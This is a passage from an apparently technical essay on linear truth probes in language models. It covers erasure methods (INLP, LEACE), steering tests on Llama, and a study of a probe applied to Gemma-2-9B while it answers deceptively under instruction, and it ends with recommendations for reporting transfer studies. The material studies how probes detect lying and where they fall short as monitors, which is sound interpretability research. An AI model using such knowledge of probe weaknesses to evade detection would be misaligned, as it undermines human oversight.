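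Five perpendicular directions may reflect fewer than five separate truth signals. In the earlier comparison of LDA and difference of means, the class means differed by (1, 1), and the variances along the two axes were 0.04 and 1. The LDA probe points along (25, 1) and has an AUROC of 0.9998. After INLP removes that direction, a second probe along (−1, 25) still has an AUROC of 0.75, because the class means also differ along it. If we instead remove the class-mean difference (1, 1), the classes have the same mean and no linear direction separates them. The number of INLP rounds depends partly on which direction each round removes.

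*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found the same with real data on gender. Projecting out the class-mean difference once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, so the extra rounds probably didn't remove any subtler form of the information. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is a poor method for erasing a concept and use it only to find several accurate directions. That is a reasonable use, but the count of five doesn't measure how many ways the model represents truth.

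For their other experiment they used LEACE, a method that removes the linear information about a label in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one of their five types of truth at a time, retrained a probe on each dataset, and repeated the transfer tests. The results had three parts:

- On the erased type, AUROC fell to about 0.5.
- On the other types, retrained probes still separated their own dataset's classes almost perfectly.
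- Those retrained probes transferred well to some datasets but failed completely on others, and which ones failed depended on both the erased type and the training data.

The selective failures suggest that some directions serve several types of truth but not all. Erasing the direction for any one type would have ruined the rest if all the types relied on a single truth direction, and if each type had only its own, there would have been no transfer between types for the erasure to remove.

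Ying and colleagues tried to quantify this overlap. They assumed that every possible group of datasets has its own subspace, and that a probe's AUROC above chance on a target dataset is the sum of its reliance on the subspaces that the source and target share. In their model, erasing a dataset deletes the subspace of every group that includes it. They then looked for the set of subspaces with the smallest total size that could reproduce the measured AUROCs. The largest subspaces in that set were shared by three to six datasets.

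This estimate is less convincing than the erasure experiment behind it. AUROC is not additive, since it levels off as SNR grows. The search for the smallest total also favours widely shared subspaces, because a subspace used by six datasets adds no more to the total than one used by a single dataset. The preference for three to six datasets may partly result from this way of counting.

### If a probe transfers, does the model use the direction?

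A label can be readable along a direction that the model does not use, so testing for influence requires changing the activations. Ying and colleagues did this with the directions from stratified INLP. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. For each question they calculated

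log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then multiplied a direction by −2, added it to the output of the layer 15 MLP, and measured how much this difference changed. They compared 14 domain-specific directions with one general direction.

| Direction | Average change | Change where the model was most confident in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | +0.05 | About +0.10 |
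| General | −0.07 | About −0.11 |

The effects are very small. If these are natural logarithms, a change of +0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. Results hardly changed on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The domain-specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

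Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, which suits directions from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also had to detect sycophantic lies. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction combines domain-specific directions, and only the domain-specific directions influence the model's output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The example without a shared coordinate illustrates this possibility, since joint training there produced a good probe by adding unrelated directions.

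The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right. It compares one general direction with an average over 14 others on a single kind of question. Effects this small also need to be compared with the effects of random directions of the same length. Steering with the class-mean difference instead of the probe weights would be a fairer test of whether the model uses what the general probe detects, because the class-mean difference, unlike the probe weights, describes how activations change between true and false statements.

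In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer-20 activations into thousands of features. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

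They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Main test | Average over five resamples | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Aligned with the probe only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The features aligned only with the probe changed its score much more than those on both lists but had less effect on the answers. Some of this gap comes from the selection, since features had to influence the answer to be on both lists. The gap was fairly small on held-out statements. Removing features on both lists did not make the model honest. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of them in a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The experiment shows that some of what this probe detects influences the output, but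 that the probe's weights are a poor way to identify which part.

A direction that can be read in new settings may or may not control a model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma for whether a past gain or loss had been realised. This direction could be read under prompts that were not used to find it, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), by contrast, adding a direction for language reliably changed the output language across several model families.

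### What a transfer study should report

A single transfer score does not rule out most of these alternatives. Five results would rule out many of them, and most of these results need only activations and labels the researcher already has.

| Result | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Transfer in both directions | One dataset's probe may use a shared direction while the other's mostly uses a direction of its own |
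| Accuracy and AUROC | A drop in accuracy alone points to the threshold; an AUROC well below 0.5 points to a reversal |
| The target's own probe, on held-out examples | The frozen probe may score poorly because the target contains little linear information |
| A text-only classifier, trained on the source and frozen | Shared wording can produce both success and reversal |
| A covariance-weighted cosine with the target's own probe | The plain cosine includes differences that do not affect any score |

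Studies should report transfer scores separately for each direction, from A to B and from B to A, because an average can hide a large gap. For DINOv3, Kutluozen and colleagues found correlations of 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. Comparing each score with that of the target's own probe helps show whether such a gap comes from the probes or from one target being harder.

The text-only classifier has to go through the same transfer as the probe, because its accuracy within a single dataset can be very different, as it was for the number comparisons. Garg suggests expressing a probe's score as a share of the room above the floor:

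(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, with a ceiling of 1, the formula gives (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94. The formula is misleading when the floor is well below chance, as in the transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than", so Garg compares the raw scores in that case. Garg also recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's results, and reporting several baselines of increasing strength if no choice is obvious.

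The cosine should be reported with the covariance it uses, because the total-covariance version that Ying and colleagues recommend mostly repeats what AUROC shows. In the three-coordinate example, the probe trained on A has a total-covariance cosine of 0.45 with B's own probe but a within-class cosine of 0.20. The within-class cosine is more informative here because it shows that the probe misses most of what separates B's classes, but it is harder to estimate on real activations.

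If frozen probes transfer both ways between two datasets, doing nearly as well as each target's own probe and clearly beating the text-only classifier, a researcher can defensibly claim that each probe detects information in the model that also separates the other dataset's classes, and that simple wording cues do not explain the transfer. The researcher would also need an erasure test to claim that this information lies along a single direction, and an intervention to claim that the model uses it.
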